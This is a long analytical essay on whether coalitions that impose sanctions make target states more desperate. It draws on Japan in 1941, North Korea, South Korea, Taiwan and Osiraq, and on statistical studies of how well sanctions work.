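Japanese writers called the powers ranged against them the "ABCD encirclement", after the Americans, British, Chinese and Dutch. The idea was older than the oil embargo. *Japanese Policy*, a news report of 21 July in the Papers Past archive, quotes a Tokyo daily on the "American encirclement of Japan", several days before the freeze. The complaint grew as the coalition did. By 1 August, after the Dutch had acted, the Tokyo press was describing an encirclement by an alliance, according to *American Opinion Reacts To Bombing Of Gunboat*, also in Papers Past.

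Japan's leaders used similar words in private. In a 31 July cable to Japanese diplomats, reproduced by the online archive ibiblio, Foreign Minister Teijiro Toyoda wrote that Japan must break an "ever-strengthening chain of encirclement" and secure the raw materials of the South Seas. The cable is better evidence than a newspaper, though Toyoda also seems to have wanted the Germans to accept his reasoning. Japan accused the United States and Britain of inducing the Dutch to join the freeze and of "perfecting an encirclement" in the memorandum it delivered on the day of Pearl Harbor (text from History on the Net).

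The American ambassador, Joseph Grew, suspected that Japan's talk of encirclement was partly an excuse. According to Sheehan's (2009) repost of a history of the negotiations, he pointed out to Toyoda that Japan had first explained its move into Indochina as a reaction to encirclement and was now explaining it by the war in China, and Toyoda made no comment.

### The choice of war

On 6 September 1941, Teiichi Suzuki, the head of Japan's planning board, told a conference held before the emperor that the fuel stockpile would run out by the following June or July, even under strict controls on civilian use. Record reports that Japan's navy had 70% of the American fleet's tonnage in late 1941, and that Japanese planners expected this to fall to 50% in 1943 and 30% in 1944. Japan's leaders did not think they could win a long war, and they thought their chances, already poor, would get worse every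 year.

Complying looked no better to them. The Americans wanted Japan to leave its alliance with Germany and withdraw from Indochina and China. Japanese leaders feared that Manchuria would be next, and the war and navy ministries warned the emperor in writing that a concession now would only bring further American demands. In the terms of the first inequality, they had come to believe that q was close to p. Admiral Osami Nagano, the navy's chief of staff, argued that Japan faced ruin whether it fought or submitted, and should therefore fight.

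The government took months to reach this decision, which is some evidence against the idea that panic drove it. As late as 12 October, Toyoda told four colleagues that there was still room for an agreement with the United States, according to the Japanese archive JACAR. Later that month Hideki Tojo, the war minister, became prime minister. His cabinet offered to stay out of the rest of Southeast Asia if the Americans restored trade, guaranteed Japan's oil and stopped interfering in its war with China. Record thinks Roosevelt could not possibly have accepted this offer.

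In late November the Americans answered with another call for withdrawal. They also proposed a non-aggression pact among seven states, including Britain, the Soviet Union, China and the Netherlands. The pact would have committed many governments to leave Japan alone, much like the assurance the hopeful view recommends. Japan dismissed it as far from the realities of East Asia, in a reply translated in *Japanese-American relations (Dec. 1941)*. The proposed guarantors were largely the states that Japan believed were encircling it, and it was already at war with China. On 1 December, according to JACAR's *The 8th Imperial Conference*, Japan's leaders formally decided to fight the United States, Britain and the Netherlands.

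### What the coalition contributed

The dates suggest that the embargo was not the only cause of Japan's turn to war. On 2 July 1941, more than three weeks before the freeze, an imperial conference approved the move into southern Indochina and resolved that the risk of war with Britain and the United States would not deter Japan. The postwar tribunal that tried Japan's leaders found, in the chapter of its judgment available as ibiblio's *The Pacific War*, that the government had decided by October 1940 to occupy Singapore, Malaya and the Dutch East Indies.

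The tribunal was trying the planners, so it had a reason to look for an early plan, but it also found that in 1940 Japan hoped to avoid war with the United States while it expanded. According to a postwar Japanese monograph reproduced by ibiblio, the naval staff had made only a very rough study of a war against Britain and the United States as of March 1941, and hopes of getting Dutch oil peacefully had been strong. Neither source is disinterested, but they can both be right. Japan had wanted the resources of Southeast Asia for years, and the loss of its oil gave it a deadline for taking them.

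The July decision is hard to separate from the pressure. Record points out that the Americans had already restricted much of Japan's trade and that Japan's leaders reasonably feared worse. A cable sent from Tokyo on 24 July, also on ibiblio, mentions reports of a possible freeze or oil embargo. The Americans imposed sanctions because Japan was expanding, which it did to protect itself against sanctions, so it's difficult to find a point at which one side was only reacting.

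The coalition's role is less clear than that of the oil. The United States acted first, supplied most of the oil and did most of the negotiating. According to Hamao (2019), the American freeze disrupted Japan's trade worldwide because many international payments went through American banks. Much of what Japan called encirclement was therefore the work of one government, and the British and Dutch measures might have achieved little without the American ones.

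The Dutch decision did matter in one respect. Japan had a peaceful alternative to American oil as long as the Dutch were willing to sell. Once they joined the freeze, Japan had lost its last partner, and conquest was the only way to replace the American supply. This is the encirclement argument in its most concrete form. We can't know whether Japan would have stayed out of the Dutch East Indies if the Dutch had gone on selling. It had failed to agree terms with them in June, when they were still willing to sell.

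Japan is a poor test of the hopeful view because the coalition against it had none of the features that are supposed to reassure a target. No international body had authorised the embargo or stated what would end it. The members all opposed Japan's expansion and had no interest in the survival of its empire, so in Thompson's terms they were a committee of hawks. The case shows that a united group of adversaries can leave a government feeling cornered, especially when they demand most of what it has conquered, but not that including a few of the target's friends would have made things worse.

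### North Korea and its neighbours

North Korea really was a proliferator, and it began its rush to build a nuclear weapon before any large coalition had formed against it. A 1994 deal had promised it reactors in return for freezing its plutonium program, but the deal collapsed in the early 2000s after American officials said that North Korea was secretly enriching uranium. In January 2003 North Korea announced that it was leaving the NPT immediately, arguing that it had already served 89 days of the required notice in 1993. According to Mutalov, the Security Council held off on sanctions to leave room for diplomacy.

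North Korea restarted its plutonium production in the months before the United States invaded Iraq. It may well have felt threatened, but a coalition had not surrounded it. The pressure came mainly from Washington, which had named both countries as part of an "axis of evil." China was still North Korea's trading partner and soon became the host of the Six-Party Talks.

The talks offered North Korea a better way out than Japan was ever offered. In the statement of September 2005, the other five governments said they were willing to provide energy aid and economic cooperation, and the United States and Japan promised to work towards normal relations. The parties agreed to proceed step by step, "commitment for commitment, action for action". But in the same month the US Treasury accused a bank in Macau of laundering money for North Korea, and the authorities there froze about $25 million in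 North Korean accounts. North Korea stayed away from the talks, launched missiles in July 2006 and tested a nuclear device that October.

China and Russia then voted for resolution 1718, which banned sales of heavy arms and luxury goods to North Korea. North Korea returned to the talks within about two months, whereas its behaviour should have worsened if losing its protectors had made the government desperate. In 2007 it shut down its reactor at Yongbyon after securing promises of fuel aid and the release of the money in Macau. The negotiations ended in December 2008 in a dispute over how to verify its declarations, and North Korea tested again in 2009 and 2013. After each test the Council added to the sanctions, but most of North Korea's ordinary trade with China remained legal.

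The Security Council seriously tightened its sanctions on North Korea in 2016 and 2017. Mutalov says this happened because North Korea's weapons were improving quickly and because the Trump administration wanted sanctions it could later trade for disarmament. The Council, with China and Russia voting in favor, banned North Korea's exports of coal, iron, seafood and textiles and limited its fuel imports. Over the same two years, North Korea carried out three nuclear tests, and in November 2017 it launched a missile that appeared able to reach the American mainland.

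North Korea's tests led the Council to impose sanctions, and more tests followed. We can't tell from this order of events whether the sanctions sped up the programme or North Korea was carrying out a plan it already had. The pattern seems to match what the encirclement view predicts. It also fits the conclusion of George Lopez, a sanctions scholar cited by Davenport, that very punitive measures against whole sectors of an economy more often make a government double down than change course.

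In April 2018 North Korea's leader, Kim Jong Un, announced a halt to nuclear and long-range missile tests, and in June he met President Trump in Singapore. At their second summit, in Hanoi in February 2019, Kim offered to dismantle facilities at Yongbyon in return for an end to the main sanctions imposed in 2016 and 2017. Trump refused, and a short meeting at the Korean border that June did not lead to a deal.

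Kim began negotiating soon after the harshest sanctions were imposed and asked for relief from exactly those sanctions, which suggests that they hurt. But he had also declared his nuclear force complete in November 2017. A government whose dash for weapons has succeeded is freer to stop testing and talk, and may use the talks to get rid of the sanctions while keeping the weapons. Trump had also threatened to destroy North Korea in 2017, and a new South Korean president was eager for negotiations. The timing fits all of these explanations. The episode does show that a government under sanctions from the whole Security Council can still bargain, so if North Korea felt surrounded, that didn't automatically lead to a desperate gamble.

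Even in 2017 the coalition did not fully surround North Korea. The United States asked the Security Council for a full oil embargo that September, but China and Russia would accept only limits. China remained North Korea's main supplier and kept sending it crude oil, whereas Japan had lost access to nearly all its foreign oil within weeks. China and Russia later blocked further sanctions, and in 2024 a Russian veto ended the UN panel that monitored the existing ones.

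This partly supports the hopeful view. China could have cut off North Korea's oil but chose not to, plausibly because it feared the collapse of a neighbour. A coalition with such a member is unlikely to make the target as desperate as Japan became. But the limits on pressure that made a desperate gamble less likely also made it bearable for North Korea to hold out, and it kept its weapons.

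## The case that one strong state must do the enforcing

China and Russia kept the sanctions on North Korea loose enough for it to withstand. On the third view, coalitions usually produce weak pressure like this. The members spend months settling on a measure mild enough for the most reluctant of them to accept. Some then keep trading with the target or lose interest, while the target hears different demands from different governments and waits for the group to split. A single power that has something the target needs can act quickly and can end the pressure without anyone else's permission. The target may also have less to fear, because it has only one government's intentions to judge and can still turn to other partners.

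The Clinton administration spent more than a year trying to persuade the Security Council to impose sanctions on North Korea (Drezner 2000, *Bargaining, Enforcement, and Multilateral Sanctions*). It proposed sanctions in June 1994, but four months later it reached a deal with North Korea on its own. According to Paul, it promised fuel oil, moves towards normal relations and a formal assurance that it would not use nuclear weapons against North Korea. But it relied on an international consortium to finance the reactors it had promised.

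### Why cooperation can backfire

Drezner compares three explanations for why earlier statistical studies found that cooperation among states made no difference to the success of sanctions or even reduced it. The finding was puzzling because a bigger coalition cuts off more of the target's trade and should therefore win more concessions.

Coalitions may simply form over the hardest disputes. A government looks for help when it cares a great deal about the issue, and the target probably cares just as much, so sanctions would fail no matter who imposed them.

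The agreement that holds a coalition together may prevent it from making a deal with the target. States with different interests can often agree only on a principle, and principles are hard to compromise on. In late 1990 Iraq offered to leave all of Kuwait except two islands. The coalition had formed to defend Kuwait's sovereignty, so it had to refuse.

Coalition members may also agree on sanctions and then abandon them. After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, President Jimmy Carter announced an embargo on grain sales to the Soviet Union, and eight days later the other main exporters promised not to exploit it. Within days the Soviet Union offered Argentina 25% more than the market price, and Argentina dropped out. Australia and Canada then increased their sales. The Soviet Union imported a record 31 million tonnes of grain in 1980, and President Ronald Reagan lifted the embargo three months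 after taking office.

Drezner tested these explanations against each other using a catalogue of sanctions from 1914 to 1990 compiled by Gary Hufbauer, Jeffrey Schott and Kimberly Elliott. His main test covers 110 episodes. The leading state had no help in 61 of them and significant help in only ten. He scored each outcome from 0 (no concession) to 4 (complete surrender to a major demand).

He found no reliable tendency for coalitions to form in territorial disputes or against hostile states, and sanctions over sovereignty lasted no longer than others. These findings count against both explanations based on bargaining. It did matter whether an international organisation had called for the sanctions or enforced them.

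Drezner's regression compares sanctions that did equal damage to the target. The table below converts its coefficients into percentages of the target's national output. An entry of −2.9 means that the coalition won only as much as a single state would have won with sanctions that did less damage, by an amount equal to 2.9% of the target's output.

| Help from other states | Without an organisation's backing | With an organisation's backing |
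|---|---|---|
| Minor | −2.9 | −0.8 |
| Modest | −5.8 | +0.8 |
| Significant | −8.7 | +2.3 |

Sanctions by coalitions do more economic damage than sanctions by single states, but not nearly enough to close the gap in the middle column. Sanctions by one state cost the target about 1% of output on average, compared with about 3.3% for those by a large coalition without an organisation's backing. The figures in the right-hand column are rough because only 24 episodes had an organisation's backing.

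The damage grew with the size of the coalition whether or not an organisation was involved, so Drezner doubts that smuggling was the main problem. He blames governments that changed their minds, and targets that expected them to. Both lower p, the chance of punishment for defiance, in the inequality (p − q) × C > V. Suppose, with invented figures, that the programme is worth 50 to the target (V) and q is 0.2. If a single state threatens a punishment (C) of 80 and p is 0.9, the left side is 56 and the target complies. If a coalition threatens 100 but the target sees a 40% chance that it will collapse, p falls to 0.54 and the left side is 34, so the target waits.

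An international organisation can hold a coalition together in several ways. It can channel money to members hurt by the coercion, as happened with Jordan and Turkey during the sanctions on Iraq. Its regular meetings let each government see that the others are standing firm. It also gives leaders an excuse at home for taking part. In 1993 and 1994, Japan was reluctant to sanction North Korea without UN backing, partly because its political parties had embarrassing financial links to an association of Korean residents.

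All of this reassures the coalition's members but does not calm the target. Drezner concludes, contrary to the hopeful view, that cooperation adds no legitimacy to sanctions. But his data record only what targets conceded, so they don't show whether a government gave in because it expected the sanctions to last or because it trusted the UN.

His result only partly supports the third view. It favours a single state over an informal "coalition of the willing", but favours a large coalition backed by an organisation over either.

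### Mixed signals from a loose alliance

The political scientist Thomas Christensen argues in *Worse Than a Monolith*, a book on the Cold War in Asia, that a divided enemy is an advantage once a war has started but a danger before it, according to a review by White (2011). This is because preventing a war requires clear and credible threats and assurances, which a disorganised alliance has trouble making.

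Before the Korean War, the United States feared that the belligerent governments of South Korea and Taiwan would drag it into a conflict, so it was vague about what it would defend. This vagueness helped North Korea's leader, Kim Il-sung, win Soviet and Chinese approval for his invasion. Later in 1950, the communist allies were too disorganised to deter American troops from crossing into North Korea. The Americans also overestimated how far China believed their assurances that they were not a threat to it.

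Rivalry inside an alliance makes this worse. In the 1960s China and the Soviet Union competed to lead world communism, and both increased their support for North Vietnam. Christensen argues that the two powers had together pushed North Vietnam into peace talks in 1954, but that their rivalry kept the Soviets from doing so between 1965 and 1968.

Two of the historians in *Roundtable, Volume III, No. 11*, by Xia, Brazinsky and colleagues (2012), doubt that the communist bloc's experience applies to alliances in general, because its ideology and leaders were unusual. Christensen accepts the point and says he never meant alliance politics to be the only cause. He thinks any alliance can suffer from poor coordination, but competitive aggression is a special danger in alliances that want to overturn the existing order. A coalition against a proliferator is more likely to suffer from poor coordination,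 which is the milder problem.

Christensen seems to contradict Thompson, who thinks that approval is informative because it comes from governments that disagree. But a coalition could have both advantages if its members argued before the decision and kept to a common line afterwards. A single state doesn't always keep to a common line either. White points out that the White House, Congress, the Pentagon and the State Department often contradict one another. In 1941, as described earlier, American officials turned Roosevelt's partial restrictions on oil into a total embargo without his knowledge.

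### How the United States stopped South Korea

Paul lists eleven cases between 1974 and 1990 in which governments used or threatened sanctions over nuclear safeguards. He counts only two as clear successes, South Korea and Taiwan, and both relied on American protection.

South Korea's president, Park Chung-hee, began a secret weapons programme in the early 1970s, after President Richard Nixon decided to withdraw 20,000 of the 63,000 American troops in the country. According to research cited in *The United States and South Korea's Nuclear Weapons Program, 1974-1976, Part I* (Burr, 2017), Park feared that the United States would eventually abandon him. A secret American report of late 1974 said Park had told journalists that he wanted atomic bombs by 1977. South Korea was also negotiating to buy a French reprocessing plant, which could extract plutonium from spent reactor fuel.

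American officials looked for something South Korea needed that they could use as leverage. *Memorandum From Jan Lodal and David Elliott of the National Security Council*, sent to Henry Kissinger, the secretary of state, described a plan to warn South Korea that reprocessing could jeopardise American nuclear assistance, particularly a pending loan for a power reactor.

South Korea refused to cancel the plant in September 1975. According to a declassified American paper in the National Security Archive, there was "an element of bluff" in its position, and its government seemed to expect the United States to back down. In October the South Korean ambassador argued that the plant was too small to make weapons material. An American official answered that it could produce 20 kilograms of plutonium a year, enough for about three bombs. The ambassador called this "devastating" and conceded that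 his government might have to cancel.

Park ended the talks with France in January 1976, and under heavy American pressure he suspended the whole weapons programme that December, according to the Nautilus Institute's *Park Chung Hee, the CIA, and the Bomb*, though some of the work continued.

The United States did most of the coercing, but it needed other suppliers to cooperate. Canada made South Korea's ratification of the NPT a condition of selling it a reactor, and South Korea ratified in April 1975. A French official told the Americans that France would not object to losing the reprocessing contract if its company received compensation. If France had insisted on selling, the American threat would have been weaker, because, according to the same American paper, leverage shrinks when a buyer can go elsewhere.

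### Taiwan's broken promise

Taiwan took longer. The Taipei Times (1999) reports that in 1974 the CIA concluded that Taiwan's small nuclear programme was meant to give it the option of building a weapon, and that Taiwan could build a device in about five years. In September 1976, after IAEA inspectors had found suspicious work, Taiwan's leader, Chiang Ching-kuo, promised not to reprocess spent fuel. The inspectors detected new violations the next year, according to The Diplomat's *Declassified US Attempts to Rein in Chiang Ching-kuo's Nuclear Ambitions* (2016).

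American officials secretly confronted Taiwan in 1976, 1977 and 1978. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Taiwan's Former Nuclear Bomb Program Revealed* describes their demand that Taiwan dismantle its plutonium facilities and return plutonium that the United States had supplied. Yet in the late 1980s Taiwan secretly began building another plant to separate plutonium.

The United States learned of it from Colonel Chang Hsien-yi, an informant inside the programme, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1988). American agents got him out of Taiwan in January 1988. Under American pressure, Taiwan stopped building the plant and shut down its research reactor.

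Taiwan's 1976 promise was worth little without continued supervision. The United States monitored Taiwan for more than a decade, with help from international inspectors and a spy, and still had to intervene again.

### Why this does not work on an enemy

An ally's dependence on its protector affects every term in the inequality. Losing American protection would have been a severe punishment, which makes C large. The Americans worked closely with both countries' nuclear programmes and had a good chance of catching them cheating, which raises p. The protector wants its ally to survive, so the ally can expect the pressure to stop once it complies, which makes q low. An ally that trusts its protector has less need for a bomb, which lowers V.

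The method is risky. Park wanted a bomb because he feared abandonment, so threatening to abandon him could have given him more reason to build one. A declassified telegram in the National Security Archive, apparently from the American ambassador, says the South Koreans resented the "arm-twisting" and expresses reluctance to force a major confrontation with Park. The pressure worked because the United States was visibly willing to keep protecting South Korea if it gave up the plant.

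An adversary has no such protection to lose. It may want the bomb to deter the state that is coercing it, in which case new threats make the bomb more valuable and that state's promises harder to believe. Paul lists India, Pakistan, South Africa, Brazil and Argentina as countries whose policies American sanctions did little to change. South Korea and Taiwan therefore show that a protector can restrain its clients, but they offer little evidence of how the United States could restrain North Korea or Iran.

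A single power can lose interest, just as a coalition can. The United States cut off aid to Pakistan over its nuclear programme in April 1979. After the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan that December, the Americans needed Pakistan as a base for the Afghan resistance, and the Reagan administration made little effort to tie aid to the nuclear issue. The United States suspended aid again in October 1990, after the Soviet army had left and Pakistan had had a decade to continue its nuclear work.

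### Israel's strike on Osiraq

Israel had no aid or protection to withhold from Iraq. In June 1981 its aircraft destroyed Iraq's Osiraq reactor. Menachem Begin, Israel's prime minister, said that Iraq had intended to use the reactor to make bombs that would eventually explode in Israel. The Security Council unanimously condemned the attack in resolution 487.

Iraq carried on its weapons work at the unmarked sites described earlier. After the Gulf War, UN inspectors discovered that Iraq had been enriching uranium with electromagnets, a technique the United States had used to make the Hiroshima bomb. The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer has found that Iraq's weapons effort became more determined and more secret after the attack. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that one resolute state deters better than a group.

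Supporters of the raid argue that it bought time. Israel said the delay would allow progress towards peace before any Arab state had nuclear weapons, and would let Israel prepare in case that failed. Italy had been negotiating to sell Iraq a heavy-water reactor and a reprocessing plant, but stopped after the raid because it feared another Israeli attack. Iraq still had no bomb when it invaded Kuwait nine years after the raid. Paul, who is sceptical of such attacks, accepts that this one may have lengthened the time Iraq needed to build one.

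The raid could have both slowed Iraq down and made it more determined, and the strikes on Iran have raised the same possibility again. Supporters of the third view can fairly add that the raid was not a test of coercion, because Israel made no demand that Iraq could have met to avoid the attack. But without such a demand, the raid gave Iraq a reason to hide its program rather than stop it.

Israel also could not control what happened in the time it had gained. Iraq's programme ended because Saddam Hussein invaded Kuwait and a coalition with a UN mandate then defeated him and sent in inspectors. Paul quotes an American nuclear expert who thought that if Saddam had waited, he would have had a bomb and the means to deliver it.

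## Success rates, economic damage and public reaction in the statistics

Iraq lost its nuclear programme partly because Saddam Hussein invaded Kuwait too early, and no one can tell from a single case how much of an outcome was luck. Political scientists try to average out the luck by comparing hundreds of disputes. They have measured how often targets concede, how badly sanctions damage the targets' economies and how their citizens react. None of this measures how encircled or desperate a leader feels. A frightened government may concede, so even a high success rate for coalitions would not show that coalitions are reassuring.

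### Two datasets with opposite answers

Much of the early statistical research relied on the catalogue by Hufbauer, Schott and Elliott, which Drezner also used. It puts the success rate of sanctions at 34%, which both believers and sceptics cited as support, according to the National Academies' *International Conflict Resolution After the Cold War* (2000). Studies using the catalogue repeatedly found that sanctions by single states succeeded more often than those by coalitions.

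*Multilateral Versus Unilateral Sanctions Reconsidered* (Bapat and Morgan, 2009) checked this against a newer dataset, Threat and Imposition of Economic Sanctions (TIES), and found the reverse. The first version of TIES covered 888 cases between 1971 and 2000. *Threat and Imposition of Economic Sanctions 1945-2005* (Morgan, Bapat and Kobayashi, 2014) extended it to 1,412 cases, with known outcomes for 1,024.

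| Who threatened or imposed sanctions | Cases with a known outcome | Target gave in | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| One state | 689 | 214 | 31% |
| Several states | 335 | 170 | 51% |

A success here means that the target gave in to at least part of the demand. (A note to the published figures mentions another definition, but only this one fits the totals.)

TIES covers a different mix of cases from the older catalogue. It includes 567 cases in which states threatened sanctions but never imposed them, and almost half of its cases are trade disputes. Its cases last 2.4 years on average, compared with 6.4 in the older catalogue, which Morgan and colleagues attribute partly to their decision not to concentrate on famous cases. Sanctions often become famous because they drag on without result, so if coalitions that win quickly attract little notice, a catalogue of famous cases will make coalitions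 look less effective than they are.

The TIES researchers searched news archives, wrote a summary of each dispute and then scored it. If a threat disappeared from the news for a year, they treated the case as over and counted any later threat as a new case. They also opened a separate case for each target. Between 2000 and 2005, the United States threatened many countries to get treaties exempting Americans from prosecution at the International Criminal Court. That campaign accounts for 71 cases, or 5% of the dataset.

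Trade disputes are also a poor guide to nuclear ones, since governments usually give up tariffs more readily than nuclear weapons. But Walentek (2019), in *Instrumental or Symbolic?*, reports that the advantage Bapat and Morgan found for joint sanctions was particularly clear in security disputes.

A success rate also doesn't distinguish a target that waits out the sanctions from a desperate one that rushes to build a bomb. TIES records whether the target gave in, the sender gave in, the two sides settled or they reached a stalemate. Both cases could count as stalemates, although only the rush to build a bomb is the danger that the encirclement view describes.

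### Several demands and one organisation

Bapat and Morgan tested three explanations for the older finding that coalitions do worse. Walentek says two of them resemble explanations that Drezner examined: that coalitions form over the hardest disputes, and that their members drop out. The TIES data supported the third, which concerns the number of demands.

Suppose three states impose sanctions on a government over its uranium enrichment and its missiles. A neighbour within range cares mostly about the missiles, and two distant powers care mostly about the enrichment. The target can offer the neighbour to scrap the missiles but keep enriching, hoping the neighbour will then drop its sanctions. It can offer the other two to stop enriching but keep the missiles. If the sanctions were only about enrichment, the three states would still disagree about how much to allow, but the target couldn't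 divide them by trading one issue for the other.

The example illustrates a general result in voting theory. When a group decides several issues at once, there may be no settlement that a majority prefers to every alternative, so a target can keep proposing new settlements. An international organisation can limit this by writing the demands into one text and requiring a joint decision to lift the sanctions. Consistent with this, Bapat and Morgan found that joint sanctions worked best when they concerned a single issue or when an organisation coordinated them. Walentek warns that the data contain few joint sanctions over several issues, so a few coding errors could have produced part of this result.

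Bapat, Heinrich and colleagues (2013), in *Determinants of Sanctions Effectiveness*, tested which findings hold up across different statistical models. They took 18 factors that other researchers had linked to success and ran a regression for every possible combination, 262,143 in all. Severe economic cost to the target and the involvement of an international institution were reliably associated with success, both for threats and for imposed sanctions. Having more than one sender made no consistent difference.

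This seems to conflict with the 20-percentage-point gap in the table, but the studies cover different years and Bapat and colleagues count negotiated settlements as successes, so the results don't directly contradict each other. A plausible explanation is that coalitions tend to do more economic damage and work through institutions more often, and that these factors matter more than the number of members.

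The results for multiple demands are more mixed than the theory suggests. In the same study, sanctions involving several issues were less likely to succeed as threats but more likely to succeed once imposed. Bapat and colleagues did not test how the number of issues interacts with the number of senders, which is what the theory is about.

Walentek's own model gives one reason why an organisation would help. Suppose that joining sanctions costs a state c in lost trade, and that it gains b when its partner joins too. If the two states will never meet again, each does best by letting the other bear the cost, and neither imposes sanctions. If they expect to meet again with probability w, cooperation can last as long as

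w ≥ c/b.

With a cost of 30 and a benefit of 100, the chance of another meeting must be at least 30%. Members of an organisation meet constantly, so this condition is easy to satisfy. In the TIES data, Walentek finds that states were more likely to impose sanctions jointly if they had a record of complying with earlier sanctions and had spent years together in an organisation that coordinates them.

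The organisation holds the senders together, as in Drezner's account, but does not necessarily make the target feel any safer. Institutions do help, as the hopeful view predicts, but they would also help if all they did was make the pressure last.

### Threats that leave no sanctions to count

A target that expects severe sanctions may give in to the threat alone. Researchers who count only imposed sanctions miss these successes and are left studying the more stubborn targets. Nooruddin (2002), in *Modeling Selection Bias in Studies of Sanctions Efficacy*, calls this problem "strategic censoring". He models the decision to impose sanctions together with their outcome and finds that the two are linked.

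The invented figures below show how badly this can mislead. They cover 100 disputes in which a coalition makes the threat and 100 in which a single state does.

| | Targets that yield to the threat | Targets that yield after sanctions | Success rate of imposed sanctions | Overall success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coalition | 50 | 10 of the other 50 | 20% | 60% |
| Single state | 10 | 27 of the other 90 | 30% | 37% |

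The coalition succeeds much more often overall, but its imposed sanctions look less effective because half of its targets give in before it imposes any. In the real TIES data, 262 of 576 successes (45%), counting negotiated settlements, came before anyone imposed sanctions.

Offers show a similar pattern. Bapat and colleagues found that threats worked better when the sender also offered something, such as aid or trade concessions, but that the benefit was unclear once sanctions had begun. They suggest that targets willing to settle in return for an offer had already done so before sanctions began. The finding therefore does not show that offers to a government already under sanctions are useless.

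Nicholas Miller applied this reasoning to nuclear weapons in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014). In the late 1970s Congress passed laws that made the threat of American sanctions against proliferators much more credible. Miller argues that since then, governments that depended on the United States for trade or protection have mostly decided not to start a weapons programme. The governments that did start one were insulated from American pressure, so sanctions against them usually failed. He supports this with statistics on nuclear programmes from 1950 to 2000 and the cases of South Korea and Taiwan, which both began their programmes before the threat was clear.

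It is hard to prove that a threat caused something not to happen. The NPT was also gaining members in these decades, and some governments may never have wanted a bomb. But if Miller is right, the low success rate of sanctions against existing programmes is a poor measure of the threat's value. His evidence concerns threats from one powerful state, so it supports the third view more than the first. A coalition might extend the effect to countries that depend mainly on Europe or China, although his study doesn't test this.

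Selection could also make the raw figures understate what a coalition achieves, because coalitions may form against unusually hard cases. Drezner, however, found no reliable sign of this.

Coalitions may also form where success is easier. Wei (2023), in *Strategic Third-Party Actors in Economic Sanctions*, finds that a leading state is less willing to form a coalition when its potential partners want different things, and more willing when they would add to its coercive power. The coalitions we observe therefore tend to be stronger and more united. A state that would have led a weak, divided coalition may have acted alone instead, and that dispute appears in the data as a unilateral case. This would make coalitions look more effective than they are.

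Walentek's results favour the view that states cooperate to make sanctions more effective, but leaders may also want a coalition for reasons unrelated to the target. In October 2006 the US secretary of state, Condoleezza Rice, said Russian and Chinese participation had made the threat of sanctions on North Korea more powerful and more credible. Walentek suggests she may have been speaking to American voters.

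The end of the Cold War also complicates the statistics. Morgan and colleagues show that joint sanctions became more common in the early 1990s and that successes increased from 1990 to 2005. They suggest that effectiveness may depend on cooperation among the great powers. But many targets had also just lost a Soviet patron, and might have conceded more readily whether they faced a coalition or the United States alone. In that case, the target's isolation would explain some of the success credited to joint action, and that would fit the encirclement view at least as well as the hopeful one.

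### What UN sanctions achieve

The Targeted Sanctions Consortium, a group of more than forty scholars and officials, separately studied the UN's "targeted" sanctions, which fall on particular leaders, companies or goods rather than a whole economy. The group split the sanctions on each country into episodes, starting a new one whenever the measures or their main purpose changed, and judged each episode by how well it coerced the target, constrained it, or signalled that the target had broken an international norm.

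The table compares the preliminary rates in the Targeted Sanctions Consortium's *Designing United Nations Targeted Sanctions* (2012) with the later ones in Biersteker and van Bergeijk, in *How and When Do Sanctions Work?*

| Purpose | Effective, preliminary figures | Effective, later figures |
|---|---|---|
| Coerce | 13% | 10% |
| Constrain | 42% | 27% |
| Signal | 43% | 27% |

The success rates fell between the two sets of figures, which shows how much they depend on judgement. The preliminary analysis covered only 56 episodes, so changing the verdict on one could move a rate by nearly two percentage points. The purposes still ranked in much the same order, with UN sanctions constraining or signalling far more often than they coerced.

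The Targeted Sanctions Consortium's 10% is not directly comparable with the 51% for joint sanctions in TIES, so the gap does not show that the UN weakens a coalition. The consortium used a stricter test and treated threats differently, and its data contain no unilateral sanctions for comparison. It also notes that the Security Council often acts only once a situation is already dire, another form of the hard-case problem. All 56 episodes combined sanctions with other measures, such as negotiations or the threat of force, so it is hard to tell what the sanctions achieved alone.

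Few of these episodes resemble a dispute with a proliferator. According to Sue Eckert, one of the consortium's leaders, 59% of them concerned armed conflict. The consortium included Iran and North Korea but left out Iraq. Sabatini and Isard (2025), in *Understanding and improving sanctions today*, counted 596 active sanctions worldwide at the end of 2023. The UN accounted for only 6% of them, and the United States for 47%.

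That 6% understates the UN's influence. Biersteker, Eckert and colleagues (2018) note in *UN targeted sanctions datasets (1991–2013)* that states and regional bodies rely on UN sanctions to justify their own. A target may therefore see a Council vote as the start of pressure from several directions. The consortium warned in its early findings that broader unilateral and regional measures can weaken UN sanctions and confuse those who have to apply them. Such measures may also leave the target unsure which demands it has to meet.

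The difference between constraining and coercing matters especially for proliferators. Sanctions that keep centrifuge parts out of a country count as effective even if its government never changes its mind. But to that government, a successful constraint looks like the loss of suppliers that defines encirclement. The score doesn't show whether the government responded by slowing down, looking for smugglers or hurrying with what it already had.

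### Economic damage and who bears it

Matthias Neuenkirch and Florian Neumeier, in *The Impact of UN and US Economic Sanctions on GDP Growth* (2015), compared 160 countries, 67 of which came under sanctions, between 1976 and 2012. They estimate that UN sanctions lowered annual growth in output per person by more than two percentage points, and that the effects lasted ten years and added up to a loss of 25.5%. American sanctions lowered annual growth by about one point or slightly less, and their effects lasted seven years. Their estimated total loss of 13.4% was not statistically significant.

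These figures are consistent with Drezner's finding that coalitions do more damage. They probably also include the economic effects of war or political collapse, which countries under UN sanctions are often experiencing. American sanctions include many mild measures, which lowers their average effect. The two groups also overlap, since the United States often adds its own sanctions to the UN's.

Heavier economic damage can push a target to comply or, if it sees no acceptable way out, to rush to build a nuclear weapon. An estimate of lost output is not enough to predict which will happen.

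A government can also shift the damage onto other people. Kaempfer and Lowenberg (1999), in *Unilateral Versus Multilateral International Sanctions*, use a model of competing interest groups to explain why joint sanctions can do more economic harm but achieve less politically. They point to the profits that scarcity creates. If fuel costs $1 a litre abroad and sells for $3 inside a country under embargo, anyone with permission to import it, or protection to smuggle it, makes up to $2 a litre. If the government gives import permits to army officers and loyal businessmen, ordinary consumers pay its supporters.

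Joint sanctions can create larger profits of this kind because they make goods scarcer, while coalition members who cheat keep some supplies coming in. Meanwhile, the opposition loses money and influence. Kaempfer and Lowenberg add that sanctions by a single country with close ties to the target often achieve their political aims, which fits the American success in South Korea.

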